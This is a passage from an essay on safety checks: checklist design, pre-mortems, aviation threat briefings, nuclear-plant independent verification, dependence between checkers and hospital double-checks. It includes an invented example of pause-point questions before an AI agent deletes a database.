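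The natural order for a checklist is the layout of the controls or the sequence of the work, because people can then complete it without searching or jumping about. It also makes sense to put the most dangerous items early, in case something interrupts the crew. The drawback of a fixed order is that it makes the list easy to recite.

Barshi and Healy (1993), whose study is also in the NASA bibliography, tested this with pen and paper. Participants proofread sets of multiplication problems for errors, as a stand-in for running a checklist. Those who saw the operations in a different order in each set found significantly more errors than those who always saw the same order. Adding alerts to break up the routine also helped. Proofreading multiplication is not much like preparing an aircraft, and the steps of a read-do list can't be reordered if they depend on each other. Where the order doesn't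 matter, though, changing it occasionally seems an easy way to keep people attentive.

Some modern aircraft have electronic checklists that sense the state of a system. This removes the problem of a pilot saying "set" without looking, at least for items with sensors. Boorman (2000), drawing on the Boeing 777, argued that electronic checklists can reduce or eliminate certain errors but may also introduce new ones.

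### Cutting ten items to four

The invented database deletion, in which the agent's connection settings still point to the live server, shows how these rules work together. Suppose a cautious engineer writes this list for the agent:

| Original item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the request carefully | Cut | Nobody can tell from the answer whether the agent did it |
| 2. Make sure the plan is sensible | Cut | The reasoning that produced the plan would also approve it |
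| 3. Check the command's syntax | Cut | The database rejects a malformed command and deletes nothing |
| 4. Check that the account may delete databases | Cut | The server refuses if it may not |
| 5. Check that this is the right database | Reword | Dangerous to miss, but "yes" is too easy an answer |
| 6. Check that there is a backup | Reword | "Yes" hides how old the backup is |
| 7. Check that nobody is using the database | Reword | Recent activity can expose a live database |
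| 8. Check that the user has approved the deletion | Reword | The agent should have to find the approval |
| 9. Check that there is enough disk space | Cut | A shortage produces an error that the agent can fix |
| 10. Check that the new database works | Move | This belongs at a second pause point, after the rebuild |

The four that remain become questions that require specific answers:

1. **Target:** What server and database names does the connection return, and what names did the user's request call for?
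2. **Newest record:** When did someone last add a record, and what is it?
3. **Backup:** When was the last copy made that this account can restore?
4. **Approval:** Which words in the instructions allow this deletion?

In the invented case, the first answer might be "orders-live, expected orders-test", which is enough to stop the deletion. If someone had given the live server a misleading name, the second answer would probably reveal a customer's order from two minutes ago. A recent record could also be a false alarm, since automated tests may have just written to a real test database, but reading the record should usually show whether the database is live.

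The backup question shows how bad an error would be, not whether the agent has the right database. An answer of "midnight" shows how much would be lost, whereas "yes" would have sounded reassuring without giving that information. The question includes the account because, as Waghmare and Sufi argued, a copy is little use to an agent that cannot restore it. The approval question matters most where the standing instructions forbid deletion without permission.

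The list should be read-do, so that the agent makes a new query for each of the first three items and looks up the instructions for the fourth. If it decided it was ready and then confirmed the items, it could answer them from the same text that had misled it, including the folder name "test". The pause point comes after the agent writes the deletion command and before the harness runs it. The queries must use the same connection as the command, or the agent might check one server and delete a database on another.

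The expected name in the first question must also come from the user's request, or from a list of servers that the user trusts. If the agent copied it from the connection settings, both names would be "orders-live", so the check would pass and the agent would delete the customers' orders.

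## The case for imagining failure first: pre-mortems and threat briefings

Suppose the connection settings in the invented deletion had been correct. The server is the test server, the newest record is a week old, the agent can restore last night's backup, and the user's instructions allow the deletion. The agent answers all four questions on its list correctly, deletes the database, and ruins a demonstration that the sales team was about to give with it. The engineer could have added a question about demonstrations only after thinking of them, and that question would not catch a different danger next month.

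Checklist writers mostly work from past accidents, so a fixed list covers dangers that recur in much the same form but tends to miss those specific to today's job. Those have to come from the people doing the job, who often know more than they have said. A pre-mortem is a way to draw out this knowledge before a project starts. Airline crews have only minutes, but they do something similar when they brief each other on the threats to a particular flight.

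### Klein's method

The pre-mortem comes from Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described it in five steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic.
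4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Process Excellence Network's *Pre-mortem analysis* follows an earlier book by Klein and adds a sixth step, in which the team periodically returns to the list. It allows about an hour for the exercise.

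If people spoke before they wrote, the first speaker's worry would probably set the subject for everyone else. Having the manager go first shows that criticism of the plan is acceptable, since the person with most invested in it has just offered some. Once the leader announces in step 2 that the project has failed, explaining why becomes the loyal thing to do, whereas in an ordinary meeting someone who asks what might go wrong can seem disloyal.

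Klein describes a project to supply military planners with new algorithms for air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another case, a senior executive blamed the imagined failure on a lack of time to prepare a business case before a company review. Nobody had mentioned time limits in the 90-minute kickoff.

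In both cases someone in the room already knew about the problem, so the exercise worked by getting people to speak. Klein chose the examples, though, so they can't show how often a pre-mortem finds nothing useful or sends a team after an imaginary problem.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein gave a second reason why the method works. He cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as though it had already happened. According to Klein, prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This is probably the most repeated claim about pre-mortems, but the experiment doesn't support it.

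Mitchell, Russo and Pennington wanted to know why people seem to explain past events more fully than future ones. A past event differs from a future one in two ways: it lies behind us, and we know that it happened. They therefore varied the two separately. Applied to a product launch, the four combinations would look something like this:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Past** | Last month's launch failed. Why? | Last month's launch may have failed. Why might it have? |
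| **Future** | Next month's launch will fail. Why? | Next month's launch may fail. Why might it? |

Collins explains in *The premortem* that people who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. Whether the event was set in the past or the future made little difference when its certainty was the same. A leader who says "this plan will fail, so tell me why" should therefore get about as many reasons as one who asks the team to imagine looking back on the failure from next year.

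Collins points out that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not assess the quality of the reasons. Suppose a team lists 20 reasons, 10 of which are real dangers to the project, and then adds 30% more, for a total of 26. If the extra six are as good as the rest, the team now has 13 real dangers, and its foresight has improved by 30%. If the extra six are all far-fetched, it still has 10 and must spend time ruling out six more reasons.

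*Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper about helping clinic patients stop smoking, exaggerates the claim further by stating that prospective hindsight "enhanced the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%". That would mean people became better at predicting what will happen, but the people in the experiment were told what had happened or would happen, and only had to explain it.

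It is less clear why certainty should produce more reasons, but perhaps people who are told that something might happen spend some of their effort judging whether it will. Terpini and D’Argembeau report a related effect in *Uncertainty Salience Reduces the Accessibility of Episodic Future Thoughts*, where drawing people's attention to uncertainty made imagined future events harder to bring to mind. The time at which an event is set may still influence the kind of cause people name. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, participants imagined succeeding or failing in the past, present or future, and the main shift was in how stable, or lasting, the causes were.

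### Lower confidence in the plan

Klein, Elizabeth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins tested the pre-mortem itself in 2010. They gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and divided them among five conditions. According to Collins, students who imagined that the plan had already failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

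Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence when 53 students considered a university's plan to email everyone, asking them to change their passwords within five days of a security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Only the pre-mortem group's change in confidence differed from that of the students who did the unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals lost about the same amount of confidence. That does little to test Klein's argument about dissent, because the students had no boss to offend by criticising the plan.

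Lower confidence is an improvement only if the team was too confident before. Suppose a pre-mortem lowers a team's estimate of success from 80% to 65%. The new estimate is more accurate if the plan's actual chance is 60%, but less accurate if it is 85%, in which case the team may drop a good plan. None of these experiments carried out the plan, so we can't tell from them which case applies.

Confidence would probably fall even if the plan were sound. In one experiment described by Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), people who explained a hypothetical result of a football game then judged that result more likely than did people who had explained the opposite one. In another, people gave reasons both for and against a future event, and their judgements depended on which they had given first. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a classic paper, found that people who were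 told how an event had turned out rated that outcome as more likely to have happened, whether or not the report was true. A leader who announces that a project has failed would probably have some of the same effect.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a pre-mortem to decide whether to go ahead. It matters less for Klein's version, in which the team normally intends to go ahead and uses the list to improve the plan. Evidence for that use has to show that people identify real dangers and then act on them.

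### Do people name the right dangers?

The closest test is *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a George Washington University thesis on "black swans" (unprecedented, hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks). Collins describes an experiment in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team learned either ordinary brainstorming or the pre-mortem, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

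The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which risks people had missed. A panel of senior faculty scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it. The pre-mortem teams named significantly more risks that scored highly on both. They were also better at naming the risks missed in the real project, and the panel judged their changes to the plan more effective.

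This is much better evidence than a count of reasons, because the teams' work was partly judged against what actually happened. But it comes from one project and roughly 20 teams, and a method that helps engineers foresee trouble with a torpedo fuse may do less for a hospital or a software company.

Other fields also have difficulty checking foresight against events. Hospitals use several formal methods to identify hazards in advance, including the structured what-if technique, in which a group works through "what if" questions about a process. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of such methods in surgery, describes a study in which groups using this technique found 102 risks. The top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the total estimated risk, but that figure compares the groups' judgements with other judgements,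 so it does not account for dangers that nobody thought of.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, used a design that researchers could borrow to study pre-mortems. At a community clinic for patients taking blood thinners, they compared the risks found by two forward-looking methods with those found by looking back. They also note that earlier studies had found some forward-looking methods unreliable, so two groups examining the same process may list rather different risks.

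### Do people then act differently?

In *Problems with Premortems* (2021), Gandhi worked with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer on three studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball results, predicted fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or tried to solve anagrams. Some then imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons why, while others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Participants could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising their prediction.

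The pre-mortem lowered confidence again, but people tended to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely than the others to take action. Blaming luck is reasonable for a basketball game, which the participants could not influence, but with a health goal it lets people imagine failure without finding anything to change.

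Klein's procedure differs from Gandhi's in ways that may matter. Gandhi's participants worked alone and did not have to revise a plan afterwards, whereas in Klein's version colleagues hear the reasons and the manager is responsible for acting on them. Still, a team or an AI agent gains nothing from listing reasons for failure if it then carries on as before.

A field test with 52 Army cadets was more encouraging. The cadets worked in teams on six exercises with little time to plan, using a pre-mortem for three and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the other three. Teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate when they used the pre-mortem, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. The study was small, but it measured what people did, and it suggests that the method can work in much less than an hour.

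The same research compared the pre-mortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. Among 72 people given an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. Among 82 people given an unfamiliar and complex plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. Declaring the plan a failure may therefore add little when people already understand the task well enough to see what could go wrong.

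People who use the method at work often praise it. A risk management team at EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, credited it with greatly improving project teams' ability to identify risks. These reports are weak evidence, because a project team seldom learns which of its imagined failures would have happened if it had done nothing.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about US national security strategy, describe problems that experiments with students don't capture. News of a pre-mortem may leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for the strategy. Participants may also use the exercise to water down or delay a plan in an attempt to remove every risk, and a plan with very little risk may also have little benefit. They therefore held their own sessions quietly, with a trusted group and no written record. This protects frank discussion, but nobody can later compare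 the list of imagined failures with what happened.

### Threats, errors and undesired aircraft states

A crew that flies four times a day cannot hold an hour-long meeting before each departure. Airlines instead use threat and error management, a framework that Robert Helmreich, a psychologist at the University of Texas, developed in the 1990s with James Klinect and others. Its starting point is that every flight has some hazards and even good crews make errors, so pilots should prepare for both.

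The framework has three main terms. A threat is something outside the crew's control that makes the flight harder and that they must manage, such as a storm, a late runway change or a confusing instruction from air traffic control. An error is something the crew does or fails to do that departs from what they or their airline intended. An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed, direction or configuration that results from the crew's errors and reduces the safety margin, such as too much speed on approach.

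Suppose a controller changes the runway while an aircraft is taxiing, which is a threat. If the pilots leave the old runway in the flight computer, that is an error, and if the aircraft then turns the wrong way after take-off, it is in an undesired state. The crew can stop this sequence at each point by expecting a change and agreeing what to do about it, noticing the old runway on the display, or seeing the wrong turn and correcting it. A crew that notices only the wrong turn has less time and has to get the aircraft back on course before working out why it went wrong.

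These categories differ from Reason's slips, lapses and mistakes, which depend on what was going on in the person's mind. An observer in the cockpit can see that the computer is still set to the old runway, but usually cannot tell whether the pilot forgot to change it or thought it was right.

The framework developed alongside a programme of such observations, the Line Operations Safety Audit. A trained observer sits in a spare cockpit seat on ordinary flights and records the threats, the errors and how the crew dealt with them. The records don't name the pilots, and the airline agrees not to use them for punishment. Accident reports start from flights that went wrong, while the audits also capture errors that the crew caught or that happened to do no harm. The observer's presence probably makes some crews more careful than usual, so the audits may understate how often errors occur.

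Klinect and his colleague Ashleigh Merritt reported in 2006 that an average flight in these audits had about four threats and three crew errors. Crews mishandled roughly one threat in ten, or about two for every five flights. Almost all of these flights ended safely, so accident records alone contain little information about them.

### Two briefings for the same flight

Before departure, pilots brief each other on what they are about to do. A captain who has given the briefing thousands of times might say, "Standard departure, runway two-seven, flaps five. If we lose an engine, usual procedure. Any questions?" The briefing is correct, but it mentions nothing particular to that day's flight.

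Now suppose that the crew first works out what is unusual today. Building work has closed the taxiway to the start of the runway, there is a storm to the left of the departure route, and the wind is shifting, so the controller may change the runway. They might plan as follows:

| Today's threat | Error it invites | What the crew agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Closed taxiway, so the aircraft joins the runway 900 metres along | Using figures calculated for the full runway | Recalculate from the new starting point, and both read the sign there before lining up |
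| Storm to the left of the route | Turning towards it, or leaving the route without permission | Ask for a right turn before take-off, and wait if the controller refuses |
| Likely change of runway | Leaving the old runway in the computer | If it changes, stop taxiing, enter the new one and brief again |

The first threat could be fatal. Suppose the runway is 2,800 metres long and the crew has calculated that they need 2,200 metres on a wet surface with reduced engine power. From the start of the runway, they would have 600 metres to spare. The new starting point is 900 metres further along, which leaves 1,900 metres, 300 too few. If full power reduces the distance they need to 1,750 metres, they can take off with 150 to spare. If it doesn't reduce the distance enough, they must wait or reduce the weight.

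A pilot reading "flaps" and "runway" from a checklist would get the correct answers even if no one had redone the calculation. The checklist still matters, because a crew busy discussing the storm might forget the flaps. The briefing covers threats that the checklist's designers could not have known about, and the last column of the table lists an action for the crew to take when each one appears.

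### What briefings change, and how they go stale

The evidence that threat briefings reduce errors comes mainly from the audits. Merritt and Klinect reported that crews who discussed in advance how to handle expected threats tended to mishandle fewer of them. This is encouraging, but careful crews probably both brief and fly well. The same observer may have recorded both the briefing and the errors, so a good briefing could have influenced how they recorded the rest of the flight.

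After an audit in 1996, Continental Airlines trained its pilots in managing errors, and a second audit in 2000 found clear improvements, including in how crews used checklists. Continental had no comparison group and used the first audit to change several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from briefings. A stronger test would randomly assign crews to recited or threat-based briefings and have observers who didn't hear the briefing count their errors.

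A threat briefing can also turn into the recitation it was meant to replace. If the airline expects crews to name a threat before every flight, a tired crew can say "weather, traffic and fatigue", which is true on most days and commits them to nothing. A quick check is whether the same briefing would have fit yesterday's flight, though some threats do recur. A more useful check is whether anyone has said what the crew will do differently.

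Briefings also go out of date within a single flight. The crew in the example briefs at the gate, but the wind may change while they taxi, and a plan for one runway can mislead them on another, so the third row of the table lists a runway change as a reason to stop and brief again. Imagining failures also can't supply missing facts. If nobody has told the crew that the taxiway is closed, they may discuss the storm thoughtfully and never redo the calculation.

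People also don't always speak up when invited to. McDermott (2023) recalls a project kickoff some 20 years earlier in which Klein's question about failure got everyone talking. In 2022 she attended a class that Klein taught on the method, and he gave the participants time to review the agenda. One attendee had noticed oddities in it, but nobody spoke up, even though they were there to learn how to voice doubts about a plan. A captain who ends a briefing with "any questions?" can expect much the same response, so it is probably better to ask the first officer to name today's threats before the captain has named any.

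## The case for a second, independent check: nuclear plant practice

A first officer who names the day's threats before the captain speaks cannot simply agree with the captain. Nuclear plants apply the same principle to physical work when they don't tell the checker the first worker's result. The argument is that people are bad at catching their own errors because whatever misled them is often still there when they look again. Someone who comes to the job fresh may not be misled in the same way.

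The Department of Energy's human performance handbook includes four kinds of check, which differ in who checks, when, and how much the checker already knows.

### Closing one valve, four ways

Suppose an operator has to close valve 12B so that mechanics can repair pump B. An identical valve, 12A, is next to it and feeds pump A, which is running. Closing 12A by mistake could wreck pump A within minutes.

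The simplest check is self-checking, which workers remember as STAR:

1. **Stop.** The operator pauses in front of the valve and puts other business aside.
2. **Think.** The operator compares the tag on the valve with the number in the procedure, works out what should happen (the flow to pump B should fall to zero), and decides what to do if something else happens.
3. **Act.** With one hand on the valve and eyes on the tag, the operator turns it until it stops.
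4. **Review.** The operator looks at the flow gauge for pump B to see whether the prediction came true.

Like pointing and calling, this mainly prevents slips, but it adds a prediction before the action and a comparison afterwards. If the procedure names the wrong valve, the tag will match the page and the operator will carry on.

In peer checking, a colleague stands beside the operator. The operator points at the valve and says "closing 12B". The colleague compares the tag with the procedure, agrees or objects, and then watches the operator's hand. The colleague can therefore stop a mistake before it happens. But after hearing "12B", the colleague may expect to see it on the tag and misread what is there.

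Concurrent verification also puts two people at the valve at the same time, but each reads the procedure and identifies the valve independently, and they compare answers before anyone touches it. The verifier then watches the operator close it and confirms its final position. This suits actions where a mistake would cause immediate harm. It also suits valves that have to stay partly open, because a later checker might have to turn the valve to find out how far open it was, which would change the setting.

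In independent verification, the two people work separately. The operator closes the valve and leaves. Later, a verifier takes a clean copy of the procedure, finds 12B, tests its position and writes down the result before seeing the operator's record. If the operator closed 12A by mistake, the verifier will find 12B open. Of the four checks, this is the only one likely to catch a step the operator forgot, since an operator who forgets a step won't call a colleague over to watch it.

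The drawback is the delay before the check. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives an example in which workers test a plant's emergency cooling water every three months. In the example, a worker leaves the main valve in the wrong position after one test in 100, and one in ten of these errors is not corrected on the spot. With no further checks, the water would be unavailable 0.1% of the time. Two monthly checks, each of which misses 5% of errors, reduce this to about 0.04%. Nearly all of the remaining unavailability occurs in the first month, before anyone has checked, so an earlier check would help, while more careful monthly checks would make little difference.

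A valve on a standby system can sit in the wrong position for weeks without doing harm, so an independent verifier has time to find it. A check an hour later would be too late for pump A. The same is true of an agent deleting a live database, so even a checker that never saw the agent's reasoning would have to check the command before it ran.

No published trial seems to have compared nuclear plants or shifts that used independent verification with others that did not, and serious valve errors are rare enough that such a trial would take years. In healthcare, too, Masuda and colleagues point out that guidance for nurses recommends independent checks although hardly anyone has tested whether they work. Much of the case for a second check therefore depends on reasoning about how often two people miss the same error.

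### The arithmetic of dependence

As with the pharmacy's two colleagues, a second checker catches as large a share of errors as the first only if the two are independent. Swain and Guttmann, who completed their handbook for the US nuclear regulator in 1983, thought such independence very unusual. To estimate the chance that a second checker misses an error the first has already missed, they reduced the continuous range of dependence, from none to total, to five levels.

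In the formulas below, N is the share of errors that the second checker would miss when working alone. The last two columns assume that each checker misses 10% of errors when working alone and that 1,000 errors reach the first checker, who lets 100 through.

| Dependence | Chance of missing what the first checker missed | If N is 10% | Errors that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 10 |
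| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 14.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | 22.9 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

One way to read the formulas is that the second checker sometimes repeats the first checker's miss and otherwise works independently. The repetition happens one time in 20 at low dependence, one time in seven at moderate dependence, and half the time at high dependence.

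A better second checker therefore doesn't always help much. If a plant replaced the second checker with one who missed only 1% of errors, the number of errors passing both checkers would fall from 10 to 1 at zero dependence. At high dependence it would fall only from 55 to about 50, because the new checker would still repeat the first one's miss half the time. The plant would gain far more by keeping the original second checker and reducing dependence from high to moderate, which would lower the number to 23.

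It is hard to know which level applies. Swain and Guttmann say it is best to measure how often people fail together, and to use the model only when nobody has such data. They admit that much of the handbook is their own judgement, and write that "we hope that others will verify our speculations". The 55% is therefore an informed guess, more useful for comparing two ways of organising a check than for predicting how many errors will get through.

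They offer some guidance for choosing a level of dependence. Dependence rises when two actions are close together in time or space, and when the two people have similar training, status and responsibilities. Analysts who can't decide between two levels should choose the higher one. A peer checker who stands beside the operator, shares the same copy of the procedure and trained on the same course would score high. A verifier who arrives two hours later from another team would score lower, but the delay would make no difference if both people had learned the plant from the same wrong drawing.

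Swain and Guttmann illustrate this with a tax return. If someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same order, the dependence between the two attempts is high, because the person is likely to repeat any mistake. Adding from the bottom up the second time lowers the dependence, but not to zero, since a badly written 3 may look like an 8 in both directions. By the next day the person will probably have forgotten the sums, so redoing the arithmetic then is essentially independent. But a person who misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form will probably misunderstand it again the next day, so the dependence for that error stays high or complete.

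In Reason's terms, a delay helps one person catch their own slips but helps much less with their mistakes. The main reason to involve a second person is that they may read the instruction differently. But a second person can still miss errors. For example, an accountant who prepares a tax return from the customer's own list of expenses cannot tell that a believable figure on the list is wrong.

Another of their examples shows what can break dependence. A technician uses the same test equipment to calibrate three instruments and sets it up wrongly one time in 100. If the three calibrations went wrong independently at that rate, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But a bad setup affects every instrument. Swain and Guttmann reasoned that the technician would adjust the first instrument without suspecting anything. When the second also needed adjusting, nine technicians in ten would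 become suspicious and recheck the setup, and the tenth would go on to adjust the third. The chance that all three are wrong is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

They then split the bad setups into two equal groups. Half make the instruments look slightly off, which is normal, and the technician reacts as before. The other half make them look badly off, which the technician would notice nine times in ten at the first instrument and 99 times in 100 at the second. The chance of getting all three wrong falls to about one in 2,000, and the setups that look slightly off account for 99% of it. A technician who checks only for surprising results will miss errors that produce normal readings.

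### Hiding the first result

Masuda and colleagues tested independence directly at Japan's railway research institute. Railway workers' second checks are often not independent. On some forms, the box for the second check is beside the box for the first. Workers checking that a bolt is tight may see chalk marks that earlier checkers left on it.

The researchers recruited 209 university students and analysed the results of 183, leaving out those who ran out of time or had extreme results. The students had to find four Japanese characters on 12 screens of 160 characters each. Half the screens contained none of the four, and the others contained 12 targets and 48 characters that looked similar. Clicking on a character turned it red.

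One group went through the screens once. In the other groups, either the same student or a second student went through them again. For some, the first pass's red marks stayed on the screen, and for others the software turned them back to black. A target counted as missed only if it was missed on both passes, and the students knew this.

Students missed significantly fewer targets with all four kinds of double check (one or two students, with the marks from the first pass visible or hidden) than with a single check. When one student did both passes, hiding the marks significantly reduced misses. Two students missed fewer targets than one student checking twice if the marks were visible, but one student did about as well as two if the marks were hidden. A workplace that can't spare a second person could therefore get a similar benefit by hiding the first result from a lone checker.

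Hiding the marks clearly helped students who checked their own work, but the analysis showed no such clear gain when two different students did the checking. The experiment therefore supports having a second person check, and hiding earlier answers from people who check their own work. It does not show that two people check better when they can't see each other's results, which is what independent verification in nuclear plants assumes.

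Some of the benefit may also come from spending more time. Students who could see their own marks took significantly less time on the second pass than students who checked only once. Passes with the marks hidden took longer. Masuda and colleagues suggest that seeing the earlier marks made people more confident, but they could not tell whether the marks reduced effort or drew the eye away from the characters the first pass had missed.

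Hiding the marks also eliminated false alarms. With visible marks, one student checking twice left an average of 0.12 characters wrongly marked, and pairs left 0.36. With hidden marks there were none, but the scoring explains much of this. A wrong mark counted only if it was made in both passes, and two passes that start from a clean screen seldom produce the same wrong mark.

The researchers list several obstacles to using the method at work. Someone has to clean off the chalk or print a second form. Someone also has to compare the two sets of results, which software did automatically in the experiment, and may make mistakes. Each pair was two students of the same sex who had never met, whereas a new employee checking a veteran's work may trust it too much. The task was also purely visual, while a railway worker may have to feel whether a bolt is tight.

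The size of the task probably matters too. Nobody can remember 1,920 characters, so wiping the screen made the students start again. But an operator who has just read one valve tag will remember it even if the form is blank. For a check that small, independence probably requires a different person or a long delay.

### Three checkers can be worse than two

Masuda and colleagues review earlier Japanese experiments that suggest caution about adding a third checker. In one by Shimakura and Tanaka, people checked printed addresses on envelopes, and groups of three or more caught a smaller share of the errors than groups of two.

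The usual explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. A little loafing can cancel out the benefit of adding another person. Two independent checkers who each miss 10% of errors let 1% through. If adding a third makes all three relax until each misses 25%, they let through about 1.6%.

Shigemori pointed out that Shimakura and Tanaka had not measured each person's performance or tested the difference statistically, and ran a proofreading experiment to look for loafing directly. Participants believed that they were the first, middle or last of three checkers, and they made less effort in every position. The first checker could rely on the two still to come, while the last apparently trusted the two who had gone before.

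Giving each person something different to look for seems to avoid the problem. Shimakura and Tanaka had people check sorted plastic bottles, with one checking the sorting, another the number of bottles, another the labels and another the sizes. With the work divided this way, adding people increased the share of errors caught. Shimadate, Matsui and Komatsubara found much the same with engineering drawings, where two people who divided the error types between them caught more errors than two people who both looked for everything.

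This probably works because the only person looking at labels can't assume that a colleague will catch a wrong one, but it also means that nobody else will catch a mistake that person misses. Dividing the work makes most sense when there are many kinds of error and one person can't attend to them all. For a single valve, the only thing to check is whether it is the right valve in the right position, so there is little to divide.

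### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals offer the best evidence of what happens to second checks in daily work, because many require two nurses to check certain drugs. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving medicines. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, the nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent.

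Most of the others were "primed", meaning that the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second. For example, a nurse might hold up a syringe and say, "Five millilitres of this for bed four, all right?" The second nurse then only has to see nothing wrong with what the first proposed. Primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

For an independent check, the review recommends that the second nurse work out the dose from the original order, compare it with the prepared medicine, and only then look at the first nurse's result. Westbrook's study provides little evidence of how well this works, because so few nurses did it. It does show that requiring two people to check doesn't ensure that their checks are independent, and that a manager can't tell from a record of completed double checks whether they were.

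Human Reliability (2024), a consultancy, adds that Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors when the check was mandatory. Nurses nearly always did the mandatory checks, so there were few unchecked doses for comparison. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a drug that did not require it. Perhaps they asked for help when something seemed odd, and their doubt made both nurses check more carefully. Careful nurses may also be more likely to ask for a second check.

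Other studies leave the question open. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates double-checking with a 30% lower risk of missed doses. But it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two checkers make fewer medication errors than one. Most of the studies in that review did not define independent checking or measure whether nurses did it, so their results can't show whether the method fails or nurses didn't follow it.

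A survey of 89 Italian neonatal units, *Medical error in neonatal units*, shows how hard it is to learn from comparing hospitals. Units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with units that checked every drug. But units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug, and they should have had the highest odds if the checks explained the difference. The units may instead have differed in their patients or in how willing staff were to report errors.

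Two nurses may also skip most of a double check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid, the typical participant completed one of the check's seven items. About half (48%) checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any of the other items.

Some of the reasons are practical. Human Reliability cites a 2023 study by Milic and colleagues, in which intensive care nurses said that ward layout made it hard to find a second checker, and that workload, competing priorities and the routine nature of the checks were also obstacles. Making the check independent adds to each of these problems, because the second nurse has to leave another patient, find the original order and redo the calculation. Looking at the syringe and agreeing would take a few seconds and satisfy the same rule.

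## The case against: how checks become paperwork

Two nurses tick the same box whether they each work out a dose separately or glance at a syringe and agree. Sceptics think organisations usually get the glance when they copy a practice from elsewhere without the conditions that made it work. The best-known statement of this view is *Reality check for checklists* (2009), a two-page article in *The Lancet*. Charles Bosk, a sociologist who studies doctors, and Mary Dixon-Woods, a British researcher, wrote it with Peter Pronovost and Christine Goeschel, who had helped run the Michigan project that made hospital checklists famous.

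They objected to the press crediting a simple list with an improvement that mostly came from changes in how teams worked, who could challenge whom, and what hospitals measured. They did not object to checklists themselves. Running Hospital's *Checklists ain't all* (2010), a blog post, quotes their comparison of the checklist to a MacGuffin, the object that everyone in a Hitchcock film chases but that matters little to the story. In their view, care becomes safer when hospitals simplify staff's tasks, measure the results and report them back, and improve the culture, all at the same time. A checklist helps mainly with simplifying the tasks.

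### What brought infections down in Michigan

The Michigan project concerned central lines, narrow tubes that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood by the same route. The project's checklist covered five practices: washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, using full sterile barriers, preferring the vein under the collarbone, and removing lines the patient no longer needs.

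*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) reports that the average rate across 103 intensive care units fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The initial average was far above the median because a minority of units had very high rates, and much of the improvement probably happened in those units.

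The units received far more than a checklist. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* describes teams led by a doctor and a nurse, each with a senior manager and an infection-control practitioner. The leaders had regular conference calls, coaching and two state-wide meetings a year. The project also asked infection-control staff from outside each unit to report that unit's infections, and let the units compare their infection rates.

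Suppose a nurse sees a senior doctor about to insert a line without a gown. They both know the rule, so a card that repeats it gives them no new information. Whether she speaks up depends on what happened to the last nurse who did, and on whether the hospital's managers would support her. In Reason's terms the missing gown is a violation, which a memory aid does little to prevent.

Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues gave six reasons for Michigan's success:

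- Units joined and conformed partly because other units were doing so.
- The meetings built a network whose members held each other to a standard.
- The leaders presented infections as a problem that staff could solve together.
- Several measures, of which the list was one, built a commitment to doing better.
- Infection figures put pressure on units that lagged.
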